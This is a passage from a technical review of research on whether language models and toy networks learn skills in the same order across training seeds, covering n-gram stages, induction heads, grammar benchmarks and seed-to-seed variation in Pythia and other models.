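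They compared finished networks, so their results do not show whether networks learn features in the same order. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied both circuits and the order of learning, using small networks that learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group. One such group is the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in turn.

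One can solve this with matrices. A representation, in the mathematical sense, assigns a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. The simplest useful one, the sign, assigns 1 to rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number. Combining two odd rearrangements gives an even one, just as −1 times −1 is 1. Knowing the sign narrows the answer from 120 candidates to 60. The standard representation, which uses four-by-four matrices, identifies the answer completely, as do several others.

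Chughtai and colleagues examined the weights of networks trained on seven groups, with two architectures and four seeds each. All the networks had learned to convert the inputs to matrices, multiply them, and score the candidate answers so that the right one came highest, but they did not all use the same representations. In a further 50 runs on the rearrangements of five objects, most networks learned the sign and the standard representation, some learned others, and the number of representations learned also varied. These networks were practically identical in behaviour, and their circuits used the same general method but differed in detail.

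The order in which the circuits develop is a little less arbitrary than the paper's abstract says. The networks consistently learned the sign first, and they generally learned smaller matrices before larger ones. Networks that ended up with the same representations could still learn them in different orders.

The sign's early place also fits difficulty better than usefulness. In the network that the researchers studied most closely, the sign appeared after about 250 passes through the training data and the standard representation after about 50,000. Removing the sign from the finished network raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 0.0009, while removing the standard representation raised it to 7.55. (Early in training the sign was worth more, since halving the number of candidates saves one bit.)

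This result is weaker evidence against a shared order of quanta than it may seem. The representations are substitutes for one another, so once a network has one that identifies the answer, it gains little from learning another. Quanta, by contrast, are supposed to help on different tokens, so a network that skips one predicts some tokens less well. If we treat the whole task as one quantum, every network learned it. How far the result carries over to language depends on how often different methods would work equally well for a language model, such as memorising a phrase or copying it.

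Studies of retrained language models have mostly compared outputs or large-scale structure. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the models' predictions become alike sooner and more reliably for frequent tokens and function words such as "the" than for rare tokens and content words. Late in training, the larger models' predictions grew more alike again, but the smaller models' never did. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found that four small models with different seeds had very similar overall internal organisation, though the differences grew as the models' parts specialised. Neither study pairs individual features across networks the way Li and colleagues paired neurons.

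Behaviour is the easiest standard to apply when comparing the order in which networks learn. Researchers can give every checkpoint of every run the same tests and record when each run first passes each one, without matching neurons or directions between networks. However, two runs that pass the tests in the same order may still use different circuits.

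## Word statistics, induction heads and spacing: the early order across runs

Behavioural tests are easiest to apply to the first few thousand steps of training, when a language model's predictions still resemble simple word counts. Runs with different seeds go through the same broad stages in this period, learning word frequencies first, then short phrases, then how to copy from earlier in the text.

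### From equal odds to word pairs

Before training, a network gives every token about the same probability, so its loss is 15.6 bits per token. The easiest improvement is to learn how common each token is, regardless of context. If "the" makes up 4% of a text, a network that gives it a 4% probability has a loss of 4.6 bits on each "the" instead of 15.6. The same adjustment helps in every context, so the network can learn it from every token of the training text.

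The next drop in loss comes from learning the frequencies of word pairs, or bigrams. If "the" follows "of" a quarter of the time, a network that has learned this has a loss of only 2 bits on "the" after "of". *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) reports the size of this gain for the Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models. A predictor that uses only single-token frequencies (unigrams) can reach a loss of 2.89 bits per byte, where a byte is one character of plain English, and one that uses bigrams can reach 2.04.

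Longer patterns take more training because they are rarer. Every occurrence of "one of the" contains an occurrence of "one of", so no three-word phrase is more common than the pair it starts with. There are also far more long patterns to learn, since a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 2.5 billion pairs, and a network learns what follows "of" only from text that contains "of". Even if a network started learning all these patterns at the first step, it would finish the short ones first.

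A network could learn bigrams without first learning single-word frequencies, since a full table of pairs already implies how common each word is. But a transformer scores each possible next token by adding up contributions from its parts, so what it learns about context can act as a correction to the frequencies. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) found that trained Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models all still encode the frequencies along a single direction of their internal activity. In the Pythia models, this encoding was absent at the start of training and appeared within a few thousand steps.

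*Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) measured how far a network's predictions were from unigram and bigram probabilities over the course of training. The predictions first approached the unigram probabilities, then moved away from them while still approaching the bigram probabilities, and finally moved away from the bigram probabilities too. The predictions of a network that uses more context should differ from two-word counts, so this last change doesn't mean that the network forgot the bigrams.

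A different test, in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, measured the Pythia models' loss on random text with the right word frequencies but no other structure. The loss reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, then rose until about step 1,000. One would expect a rise once a network has learned that some words tend to follow others, because in this text they don't. On random text with the right bigram frequencies, the low point came later. The seed made very little difference to these curves. Image classifiers learned to use the average value of each pixel before the way pixels vary together, so a similar order appears outside language too.

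### Comparing networks with n-gram counts

Michaelov and colleagues conducted the broadest study of these stages, analysing 1,418 saved copies of networks. The networks had 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and each was trained on either the Pile or the OpenWebText dataset. Most were transformers, but some were Mamba and RWKV models, which carry a running summary of the text instead of using attention over individual tokens.

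The researchers tested the networks on more than 110,000 words, each in a different web sentence that none of the networks had trained on. For each word, they compared the probability a network gave it with the probability from n-gram counts in that network's training data, for n from 1 to 5. If a five-word sequence never occurred in that data, they used the four-word estimate multiplied by 0.4, and so on down to single words.

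The correlation between the network's log-probabilities and those of each n-gram predictor, measured at every checkpoint, peaked first for single-word frequencies, then for bigrams, then for longer n-grams. As the networks' predictions grew closer to those of the longer n-grams, they moved away from those of the shorter ones. Smaller networks moved away less than larger ones, perhaps because they lacked the capacity to learn more. The same sequence appeared in all three architectures, so attention can't be the reason for it.

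N-gram predictors of different lengths partly agree with one another, which makes separate correlations hard to interpret. Michaelov and colleagues therefore also fitted a weighted sum of three predictors at each checkpoint:

log P_network ≈ constant + a · log P_1 + b · log P_5 + c · similarity

P_1 is the word's overall frequency and P_5 is its 5-gram probability. Similarity measures how close in meaning the word is to the words before it, using lists of numbers that represent word meanings. For example, "pilot" would score higher in a sentence about airplanes than in one about tables.

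The weights changed in three phases. In the first, the weights on word frequency and similarity rose sharply, while the weight on 5-grams dipped slightly below zero. In the second, the frequency weight fell and the 5-gram weight rose. In the third, the weights began to settle. Even late in training, the networks gave common words more probability than the 5-gram counts justified.

### What "98% of the variance" means

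The abstract states that three simple heuristics explain up to 98% of the variance in the networks' behaviour. This percentage is the share of the word-to-word variance in log-probability at one checkpoint that the weighted sum reproduces.

The 98% is the best fit for any network at any checkpoint. Each network's fit peaked early in training, when word frequency had the most influence, and these peaks ranged from 86% to 98%. The fit then fell as the networks learned to use more context, but it never dropped back below 50%, even for the largest networks. It fell most for the largest Pythia models, which were also improving on standard benchmarks at that stage.

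A fit of 98% does not mean that the network predicts 98% of words correctly, or that it has learned 98% of what there is to learn. The researchers chose new values for the formula's weights at every checkpoint, so the formula describes each checkpoint but does not explain why the weights change. The fit also ignores scale. If a network's log-probabilities were all exactly twice those of the 5-gram predictor, the fit would be perfect, even though the network would give a probability of only 1% to a word that the 5-gram predictor gives 10%.

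### Seeds that agree on the stage but not on the predictions

Michaelov and colleagues varied the seed for most of their models. They used ten runs for each Pythia size up to 410 million parameters, four for each of two GPT-2 sizes, and six for each of three architectures they trained themselves. The five largest Pythia models had one run each. Curves for different seeds were nearly identical. In the 18 runs they trained themselves, the predictions of different networks correlated at 0.93 or higher from step 80 on, even between architectures.

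The timing was less consistent across models. Larger Pythia models generally entered the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger GPT-2 model entered them later than the smaller one. Networks trained on OpenWebText generally entered the phases in fewer steps than the Pythia models, even though each step covered only a quarter as many tokens.

The correlation of 0.93 is compatible with the finding by Fehlauer and colleagues that Pythia runs grow less alike between about steps 256 and 2,000, because the two studies used different measures. Michaelov and colleagues correlated the log-probability of one word per sentence, while Fehlauer and colleagues compared the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If two networks both followed word frequencies but one was much more confident, their log-probabilities would have a correlation near 1 even though their predicted probabilities differed.

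The more sensitive measure also matches the stages. Until about step 16, the Pythia runs all gave nearly equal probability to every token. From then until step 256, they grew more alike as they learned the word frequencies. They then diverged as they began to use context, most strongly on rare tokens, where runs ended up less alike than before training. Runs with different seeds therefore start using context at about the same time, but don't learn the same things about it first. The quantization model would allow this, since it predicts random swaps in the order of quanta with similar frequencies.

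Fehlauer and colleagues caution that the training schedule may have shaped these phases, because Pythia training begins with a warmup in which updates start very small and gradually grow. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* reports on versions of two small Pythia models trained with a much longer warmup of 14,300 steps. The longer warmup had no consistent effect on the overall shape of the n-gram curves, so the schedule probably isn't the main cause of the phases.

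### Induction heads

Induction heads lower the loss further by copying from earlier in the text. Olsson and colleagues showed this with the opening of *Harry Potter*. Once the heads had formed, the network was much better at completing "Dursleys", which had already appeared several times. It got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs". The average loss still falls because repetitions are more common than such exceptions.

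Olsson et al. (2022) tracked in-context learning in 34 transformers, measuring it as how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, this difference rose from less than 0.2 bits to about 0.6, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. Networks with only one attention layer never showed this change.

Induction heads normally need at least two layers, because a head in one layer must copy information about each token into the position after it before a head in a later layer can attend to a position whose preceding token matches the current one. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the architecture so that heads could match on a blend of each token and the one before it, which makes the copying step unnecessary. One-layer networks then developed in-context learning, and deeper networks developed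 it earlier than before. This is direct evidence that a missing prerequisite had prevented or delayed in-context learning.

### What fixes the timing

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for the conditions that determine when induction heads form. They trained GPT-2 models of 50 to 350 million parameters with different batch sizes (the number of texts per training step) and context sizes (the number of tokens per text), and added six Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each they recorded when the heads' attention to the right earlier token began to rise. The number of steps followed a simple formula:

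steps ≈ e^13.26 / (B^0.369 × C^0.616)

B is the batch size and C the context size. Model size made no measurable difference. The table applies the formula to three settings, the last of which is Pythia's.

| Batch size | Context size | Steps | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,024 | about 2,900 | about 47 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | about 800 | about 420 million |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | about 410 | about 850 million |

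Larger batches and contexts reduce the number of training steps before induction heads form but increase the number of tokens, so the heads don't form at a fixed step or token count. The timing is quite repeatable when these settings are held constant. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with six combinations of batch and context size, using three seeds for each, and the timing varied little between seeds.

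The step at which induction heads appear also depends on what counts as the start. For Pythia, the formula gives about step 410, but Fehlauer and colleagues saw in-context learning improve only around step 2,000. Heads can begin to attend to the right token well before this has much effect on predictions.

A longer context can either slow or speed up the emergence of induction heads. In a minimal artificial task, Muşat and colleagues found that the time until an induction head emerged grew with the square of the context length. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict between their results and those from another artificial task. A longer context makes the right token harder to find, but in ordinary text it also provides more tokens per step and more repetitions to learn from. In their experiments, these benefits outweighed the difficulty.

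Whether induction heads form depends on the training text. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text, varying how often a token repeats an earlier one and how often the repeated token is followed by the same token as before. According to the boundary they fitted, if 10% of tokens are repeats, the same token must follow about 37% of the time for induction heads to form. If 1% are repeats, it must follow about 89% of the time.

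Reliability mattered more than frequency. When 10% of tokens were repeats and the continuation recurred 90% of the time, induction heads formed. When the two figures were the other way round, they did not, even though the text contained just as many repeated pairs. This fits an order based on usefulness better than one based on frequency alone. A head that is right nine times out of ten saves many bits on each use, while one that is right once in ten saves few. (The experiment tested whether the heads formed, though, not when they formed relative to other skills.)

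The evidence that induction heads form after models learn bigrams is stronger than the evidence for exactly when they form. Aoyama and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found this order. In their own experiments with artificial languages, induction heads never formed when the next token was independent of the current one, no matter how common repetition was, although other measures did show some copying. Learning which tokens tend to follow which may therefore be necessary for induction heads to form, rather than just something that happens earlier.

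The interval between the two stages can still vary. Larger Pythia models went through the n-gram phases earlier, but the timing of induction heads did not depend on size. Networks also start copying before they finish learning n-grams.

### Spacing and formatting

Researchers already knew to look for n-grams and induction heads. *Embryology of a Language Model* reports an attempt to map a network's development without choosing a skill in advance. It uses susceptibility, which measures how one part of a network affects the prediction of one token.

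To estimate it, the researchers make many small random changes to the weights of a single attention head. For each change they record the effect on the average loss and on the loss for the token in question. The susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(change in average loss, loss on the token − average loss)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if two quantities tend to rise together. If changes that harm the network overall are especially bad for this token, χ is negative, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. If χ is positive, the head tends to make the token less likely.

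The network had 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads across two layers, so each token had 16 susceptibilities. The researchers calculated these for 260,000 tokens and drew a map on which tokens with similar values lie close together. They coloured the map by eight patterns: the start, middle and end of words, induction patterns, spacing, brackets, other formatting, and numbers.

At step 900, when the network had learned common bigrams, the colours on the map were still mixed. Between steps 900 and 9,000, word beginnings and word endings moved towards opposite ends, and some of the spacing tokens split off. These were mostly spaces that followed other spaces, as in indented code. They lay roughly in order of how many spaces came before them, which suggests that the network had learned to count them. Induction patterns separated clearly only between steps 9,000 and 17,500, after the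 heads that copy information about the previous token had begun to form.

The researchers repeated the analysis with three more seeds, for four runs in all. Every map had the same overall shape, with the patterns in similar places and a separate region for repeated spaces. The heads responsible differed between runs, which means little in itself because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily. But two of the runs had two induction heads and the other two had only one, which renumbering can't explain.

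In two runs, the cluster of spacing tokens broke away from the rest of the map and later rejoined it. In the other two it never appeared to, and the researchers did not know why. They showed each run at only four checkpoints, so they could have missed a brief separation. The comparison was also largely visual and depended on a tokenizer that often treats single spaces as separate tokens.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) later applied the same measure to a larger network, the 14-million-parameter Pythia model. It grouped tokens by their susceptibilities and found 510 clusters, including prepositions, variable names in equations, HTML tags and Python syntax. Most of the 30 clusters sampled at random had a single theme that described over 90% of their tokens. These clusters are closer to a list of quanta than eight broad patterns are. Researchers would have to match them across checkpoints to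 find the order in which they appear during training, and also across seeds to test whether different runs share that order.

### The same timing in different layers

A skill can appear at the same point in two training runs but in different parts of the network, as *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) shows with ambiguous words. Rivière and Trott tested whether Pythia models distinguish the meaning of "lamb" in "marinated lamb" from its meaning in "friendly lamb". They measured how far apart the network's internal representations of "lamb" were in the two sentences and compared this distance with people's ratings of how related the meanings are. They also recorded how strongly each attention head attended from "lamb" to the earlier word that determines its meaning.

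They repeated this for nine seeds of the 14-million-parameter model at all 154 checkpoints. In every run, attention to the deciding word increased most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head with the strongest attention was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the others. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, but layers work in sequence, so this difference isn't.

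The runs agree on timing only to within 1,000 steps, because none of the 154 checkpoints falls between steps 1,000 and 2,000. One run could have developed the induction head at step 1,100 and another at step 1,900, and they would look the same.

It is also uncertain whether the heads are specific to ambiguous words. In the main run, Rivière and Trott inserted extra words to produce phrases like "friendly sort of lamb". One of the two most important heads then attended mainly to "of", so it seems to attend to whatever word comes just before. The other still attended to "friendly". Disabling these two heads harmed the network's ability to separate meanings more than disabling two others in the same layer did. One of the two mattered more early in training, and the other mattered more later. The most important head for a skill can therefore change within a single run as well as between runs.

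### Whether shared stages imply quanta

Gradual learning could produce the same n-gram stages in every run. Suppose a network learns three kinds of statistics smoothly, and the unlearned fraction of each shrinks as e^(−rt), where t is time and the rate r is 1 for the first, 0.1 for the second and 0.01 for the third. The network has learned 95% of the first at time 3, of the second at time 30 and of the third at time 300. On a logarithmic time axis these would look like three separate stages, and their order would be the same for every seed. But the network starts learning all three at the first step, and it has learned 26% of the second by the time it has learned 95% of the first.

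The stages also provide little evidence about whether usefulness determines the order of learning. Single-word frequencies help on nearly every token and are the simplest statistics to learn, so both the quantization model and simplicity bias predict that networks learn them first.

A shared order of stages is also a much weaker claim than a shared order of individual quanta. The bigram stage covers millions of word pairs, and two runs could learn these in different orders while their average match to bigram counts rose at the same time. If each n-gram is a quantum, the Q Sequence should also put some three-word phrases before some single words. For example, learning the common phrase "one of the" should reduce the average loss by more than learning the exact frequency of "aardvark". The observed stages are averages over many words, so they would hide such exceptions.

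Induction heads are a better candidate for a quantum, but their development is also partly gradual. *Embryology of a Language Model* notes that in the 3-million-parameter network, the connection between the previous-token heads and the induction heads began to strengthen around step 2,000. Most of the improvement in in-context learning came after about step 8,500.

A stricter test would track the loss on individual n-grams through many runs with closely spaced checkpoints. The quantization model predicts that the loss on each n-gram stays flat and then drops, and that for n-grams that differ greatly in usefulness, these drops happen in the same order in every run. If learning is smooth, the order could be just as consistent, but the loss on rare n-grams would already be falling while the network was still learning the common ones.

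## Grammar and task skills: how far the order repeats, and where runs part

The n-gram stages lump together millions of word pairs. Tests of grammar, or of small tasks such as making a noun plural, measure narrower skills that people can name. Different networks tend to learn the same skills early and the same ones late. The point in training at which they learn a given skill varies more, and sometimes one run learns a skill that another never does.

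### Grammar in small GPT-2 models

In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021) asked whether networks learn English grammar in a consistent order. They used BLiMP, a set of 67 grammatical challenges with 1,000 pairs of sentences each. Each pair has a correct sentence, such as "The groups buy", and one with a single error, such as "The groups dislike". A network passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

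They trained four small GPT-2 networks that differed only in their seed. At each checkpoint they measured each network's accuracy on the 67 challenges, then correlated these accuracies between networks. The correlation was zero before training, very high by step 10,000, and high from then on.

A network with three times as many layers learned at a different pace, so the comparison with the small ones used points where both predicted text equally well. The correlation was above 0.9. The two sizes also mostly passed and failed the same individual pairs, with an agreement of 0.83 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Three more networks, trained on web pages, subtitles and news, matched the originals less closely than networks that differed only in seed did, though the gap narrowed during training.

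Average accuracy was nearly enough to predict which challenges a network could handle. A small network most resembled a checkpoint of the larger one when the two had about the same average accuracy. Equal averages alone don't explain this resemblance, because a 5-gram predictor with the same average did well on different challenges.

However, the measure captures order only indirectly. If two networks have similar accuracies on each challenge at every checkpoint, they will reach any given accuracy on the challenges in a similar order. But their accuracies can also correlate because some challenges are easy from the start. Choshen and colleagues found that networks early in training relied on nearby words and largely ignored word order. These shortcuts raise accuracy on some challenges and lower it on others, regardless of the random seed. A high correlation late in training may partly reflect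 differences between challenges that already existed at step 10,000.

It is also unclear what makes a grammatical challenge hard for a network, since neither sentence length nor the depth of grammatical structure predicted difficulty well.

In a newer experiment, *From Parallels to Divergence*, Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) built 96 artificial languages that express the same meanings through different grammars, and trained three GPT-2 networks on each. They tested 34 grammatical phenomena. The networks learned basic word order almost perfectly but had more trouble learning which verbs take an object. A noun's role was generally easier to learn in languages that marked it with an ending, so difficulty depends partly on how a language expresses a phenomenon. The experiment tested only fully trained networks, so it cannot show the order in which they learned these phenomena.

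### Ninety-one tasks in four model families

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* is the fullest test of a shared order. It proposes the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, which predicts that networks learn skills in a stable order and that a skill built from simpler ones is learned no earlier than those simpler skills.

They wrote 91 tasks. Of these, 53 are simple, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running", or naming a country's capital. The other 38 chain simple operations together. One is to put a verb in its "-ing" form and capitalize every letter, so that "run" becomes "RUNNING". Another is to translate a Spanish word into English and spell the result backwards, so that "hola" becomes "olleh". An answer counts as correct only if it matches exactly.

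The main comparison covers ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters: three from OLMo-2, one from OLMo-3, two from LLM360 and four from Pythia. (The paper's text counts nine, but the 45 pairs in the main result require ten.) A task's emergence point is the first checkpoint at which a model's accuracy on it passed 80%, and the study compared the order of these points between models.

Copying came first in every model. It was followed by simple string operations, finding a fact in a passage and working out what a pronoun refers to, then by logic and simple world knowledge, and finally by multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning. The rank correlation between two models' orders ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. It was 0.87 for the two LLM360 models, although one had trained on a mixture with much more code.

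That last figure is hard to explain if usefulness alone sets the order, since changing the training text should change how useful each skill is. Either the two mixtures rank these skills similarly, or difficulty matters more than frequency. Deciding between these explanations would require counting how often each task comes up in each mixture.

### What the correlation depends on

The agreement drops sharply if a task counts as learned once a model reaches a fixed fraction of its own best score. The table compares the two definitions for some pairs. The last row gives the mean over 36 pairs, excluding the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

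| Models compared | Accuracy of 50% | Half of the model's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M and Pythia 1.4B | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-3 7B | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| OLMo-2 1B and Pythia 1.4B | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| OLMo-2 13B and Pythia 1.4B | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Mean of all pairs | 0.86 | 0.53 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to weak models. A model that never gets more than 6% of translations right reaches half of its best score at 3%, perhaps at the first checkpoint, even though it can't translate. A model that ends at 90% doesn't reach half of its score until 45%, much later in training. The relative definition therefore adds noise, and its low correlations understate how much the models agree.

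The fixed threshold has the opposite problem. Every task that a model never learns is tied for last place, so two models that fail the same tasks appear to learn tasks in a similar order. If two models failed the same 30 of 91 tasks and learned the other 61 in unrelated orders, their rank correlation would still be 0.69. With 12 shared failures, it would be 0.34.

Models may fail about 12 of the 38 composite tasks, since 12 end by spelling the result backwards and accuracy on most such tasks stayed at zero throughout training. Small models presumably fail the same hard tasks, which might also explain why correlations are so high between models of similar size from different families. OLMo-2 1B has a correlation of 0.92 with Pythia 1.4B, which trained on different text, but only 0.72 with the larger OLMo-2 13B.

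All 45 correlations are highly significant, but that only means they are unlikely to be zero, and shared failures alone would make them positive. A better check would compare two models only on tasks that both learn. Until someone reports that comparison, it seems fair to conclude that the models share a rough order, since some pairs agree well under either definition, and that 0.81 probably overstates how closely they follow it.

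The wide spacing of the checkpoints is another limit. Liu and colleagues put it at roughly 20 billion tokens, or about 9,500 steps of Pythia training, though their figure of about 20 checkpoints over a trillion tokens implies a spacing closer to 50 billion. After 20 billion tokens, a Pythia model has already gone through the early n-gram stages and formed its induction heads. With 91 tasks and so few checkpoints, many tasks must also emerge at the same checkpoint as others, so their order relative to each other is unknown.

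Some of the tests are small, too. Basic arithmetic has only ten questions, so scoring above 80% means getting at least nine right. A network that can solve 70% of such problems would pass by luck at about one checkpoint in seven. This matters little for the overall result, because the mean correlation is still 0.79 when a task counts as learned only after three passes in a row.

The tasks are also not quanta. Naming capitals is a single task that covers 184 countries, and each capital might be its own quantum. The emergence point is when a network first gets 148 capitals right, whichever ones those are, so two networks could reach it at the same checkpoint with lists that differ by as many as 36 countries.

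Every pair of the ten models differs in family or size as well as seed, so the comparison can't show how much of the disagreement comes from chance. It does put a rough limit on that share, because some models from different families agree well despite their different random starts. They could hardly do so if the random start alone scrambled the order of these tasks.

### Composite tasks and their parts

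In 54 of 76 cases (71%), a composite task emerged no earlier than its parts. If a composite task and its two parts emerged in random order, the composite would come last only a third of the time, so prerequisites seem to affect the order.

However, the count is generous. A composite counts as a success even if it emerges at the same checkpoint as its parts, which must be common when checkpoints are so widely spaced. A composite that the model never learns also counts, because its emergence point falls after the end of training.

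In the remaining 22 cases the order was inverted. The composite came before one of its parts in 19 cases and before both in three. Those three all involve giving the first letter of something. The simple first-letter task may be the harder test because its example input is a whole sentence ("the cat went up the tree"), while the composites start from a single word. The composite's answer is also only one letter long, so a network can give the first letter of a French translation without knowing the rest of the word, and could therefore pass before it can translate.

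If that is the reason, the inversions show that a network need not solve a task through the steps that seem obvious to a person. They are not evidence that networks combine skills before learning them.

### Predicting a learning curve from the finished network

Liu and colleagues also tested whether tasks that a network handles in similar ways have similar learning curves. To compare tasks, they represented each one by a list of numbers called a function vector. They computed it by averaging the network's internal activity at the last token of the task prompts that it answered correctly. Earlier researchers had found that such a vector captures enough of a task to make a network perform it without examples in the prompt.

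They then left out one composite task at a time and predicted its learning curve from the curves of the others. The similarity between tasks i and j is

K(i, j) = exp(−|v_i − v_j|² / 2σ²)

where v_i and v_j are the function vectors and σ sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance. It is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. The predicted accuracy on the missing task c at time t is a weighted sum of the accuracies on the other tasks at that time:

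a_c(t) ≈ w_1 a_1(t) + w_2 a_2(t) + w_3 a_3(t) + ...

Kernel ridge regression computes the weights from the similarities alone. Broadly, tasks with vectors close to the missing task's vector get more weight. The weights are the same at every t, so the method cannot adjust them to fit the curve it predicts.

For 26 composite tasks, the squared correlation between predicted and actual curves averaged 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. In OLMo-2 7B, it was highest for translating French into English capitals, at 0.99, but was only 0.51 for translating English into French capitals.

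A squared correlation measures whether two curves have the same shape, ignoring their height. Any two curves that start low and rise during training will correlate to some degree, so the natural baseline would be the average curve of all the other tasks. The average error is a stricter measure. It ranged from 0.07 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and rose by 0.135 on average when the predictions used only simple tasks. Composite tasks evidently share something that their parts lack, perhaps the difficulty of doing two operations in a row.

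A function vector can only come from a network that already answers some of the prompts correctly, so the method can reconstruct how a skill developed but can't yet be used to predict when a missing one will appear. The results support the idea that the order is related to how a network performs the tasks. They provide no evidence that different networks perform the tasks in the same way, because each prediction uses the vectors and curves of a single model.

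### Ten runs of the same model

To isolate the effect of chance, researchers must repeat a run and change only the seed. Van der Wal and colleagues did this for the five smaller Pythia sizes, with ten runs each, and concluded that training is largely stable. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks followed nearly the same path in every run, with two exceptions.

Both exceptions were runs of the 410-million-parameter model in which the loss suddenly spiked during training and accuracy dropped. They look like failed runs rather than runs that learned the same skills in a different order. They are two of the fifty runs overall, but both are among the ten at the largest size, which is the closest to models in practical use.

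van der Wal and colleagues also compared the timing of broader changes in the weights. They described each checkpoint by statistics such as the size and variance of its weights, then fitted a model that assigns every checkpoint to one of five states. In all runs except the two outliers, the network passed through the states in the same sequence. The table gives the average step of each change in thousands, with the variation between seeds. It leaves out the two outliers.

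| Parameters | First change | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 31 million | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
| 70 million | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
| 160 million | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410 million | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

The timing is very regular in models with up to 160 million parameters. At 410 million, the timing of the first three changes varies by more than 20,000 steps, even among the eight normal runs, and the reason is unknown. Nobody has shown that the states correspond to particular skills, so the table doesn't establish when models learn them.

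The two failed runs left the usual path of states well before their scores fell. This was of limited use as a warning, because the method could not predict a run's final accuracy until about step 120,000 of 143,000.

Runs with equal accuracy can still give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's choices on multiple-choice science questions with those of the original run. Agreement peaked at a kappa of about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. They suspect agreement peaked early because all the networks began by favouring the same wrong answers.

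Two runs can have a kappa of 0.5 even if they know the same things. On questions with four options, a kappa of 0.5 means that the runs choose the same answer about 62.5% of the time, if chance agreement is 25%. Two networks would agree just as often if they both knew the answers to the same half of the questions and guessed independently on the rest. To separate knowledge from guessing, one would have to check whether each run's correct answers persist from one checkpoint to the next.

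### Which predictions differ between seeds

A comparison of whole probability distributions avoids the problem of lucky guesses. Fehlauer and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two networks with probabilities p and q is

KL = Σ p(token) log [p(token) / q(token)]

summed over all possible next tokens. It is zero if the two networks predict exactly the same thing. Suppose "blue" and "green" are equally likely to come next. One network gives them 60% and 40%, the other 40% and 60%. Both have the same expected loss, 1.03 bits, yet the divergence between them is 0.12 bits. Loss measures the distance from the text, and two networks can be equally far from it in different directions.

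From about step 2,000, the divergence between seeds slowly began to fall again in the larger models. In-context learning improved at the same time, and Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may stabilise training, though the timing is the only evidence so far. In the smallest models, the seeds were about as far apart at the end of training as at the start.

Runs with different random seeds matched closely on frequent tokens, function words, and tokens that the finished model predicts with near certainty. Among less predictable tokens, how closely the runs matched depended little on whether the finished model's loss was 1 bit or 8.

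The lasting disagreement on rare words roughly fits what the quantization model predicts. Such words depend on rare quanta, which chance affects most, as the calculations for neighbouring quanta showed. A small network also has no room for most of these quanta, so if networks trained from different seeds leave out different ones, more training will not make them agree. The evidence cannot confirm this explanation, because networks that learned gradually would also have the most trouble with words they had seldom seen. The sample was also small, with five seeds and 4,662 tokens.

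Fehlauer and colleagues found much the same pattern on BLiMP, where seeds' choices between sentences first grew more alike and then less. This is compatible with the close agreement that Choshen and colleagues found in 2021, because that study mostly compared accuracy averaged over 1,000 pairs, while Fehlauer and colleagues compared the probabilities on each pair. Two networks can both score 80% on one challenge and higher on another, and still be confident about different sentences.

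### Skills that only some runs acquire

Zhao and colleagues showed that the seed can affect whether a network has a skill at all, not only the details discussed so far. In the addition experiment described earlier, all the networks had trained until they stopped improving on the lengths in their training data, so slow learning alone probably doesn't explain why some failed on longer numbers.

No network succeeded with fewer than three layers or with only one attention head per layer. Just above that minimum size, only a minority of networks did. A skill therefore becomes possible at a smaller size than a typical run needs to acquire it.

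Zhao and colleagues trained networks on a second task, which involved counting, with 250 random seeds at each network size. Average accuracy fell over part of the size range as networks got larger, because fewer runs succeeded. A larger network can therefore lack a skill that a smaller one has, which limits what we can learn from ordering skills by network size.

Chance also determines which of two rival rules a network learns. To turn "My unicorn that can fly does move" into a question, English speakers move the main auxiliary verb to the front, which gives "Does my unicorn that can fly move?" A simpler rule, moving whichever auxiliary comes first, would give "Can my unicorn that fly does move?" The example questions in the training text fitted both rules, and only other sentences contained hints about the structure of the language.

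When 10% of those other sentences favoured the English rule, some networks scored between 80% and 100% on the deciding test and others scored 0%. Even when all of those sentences favoured it, some networks still learned the wrong rule. These differences are final, so longer training would not bring the networks to one shared order.

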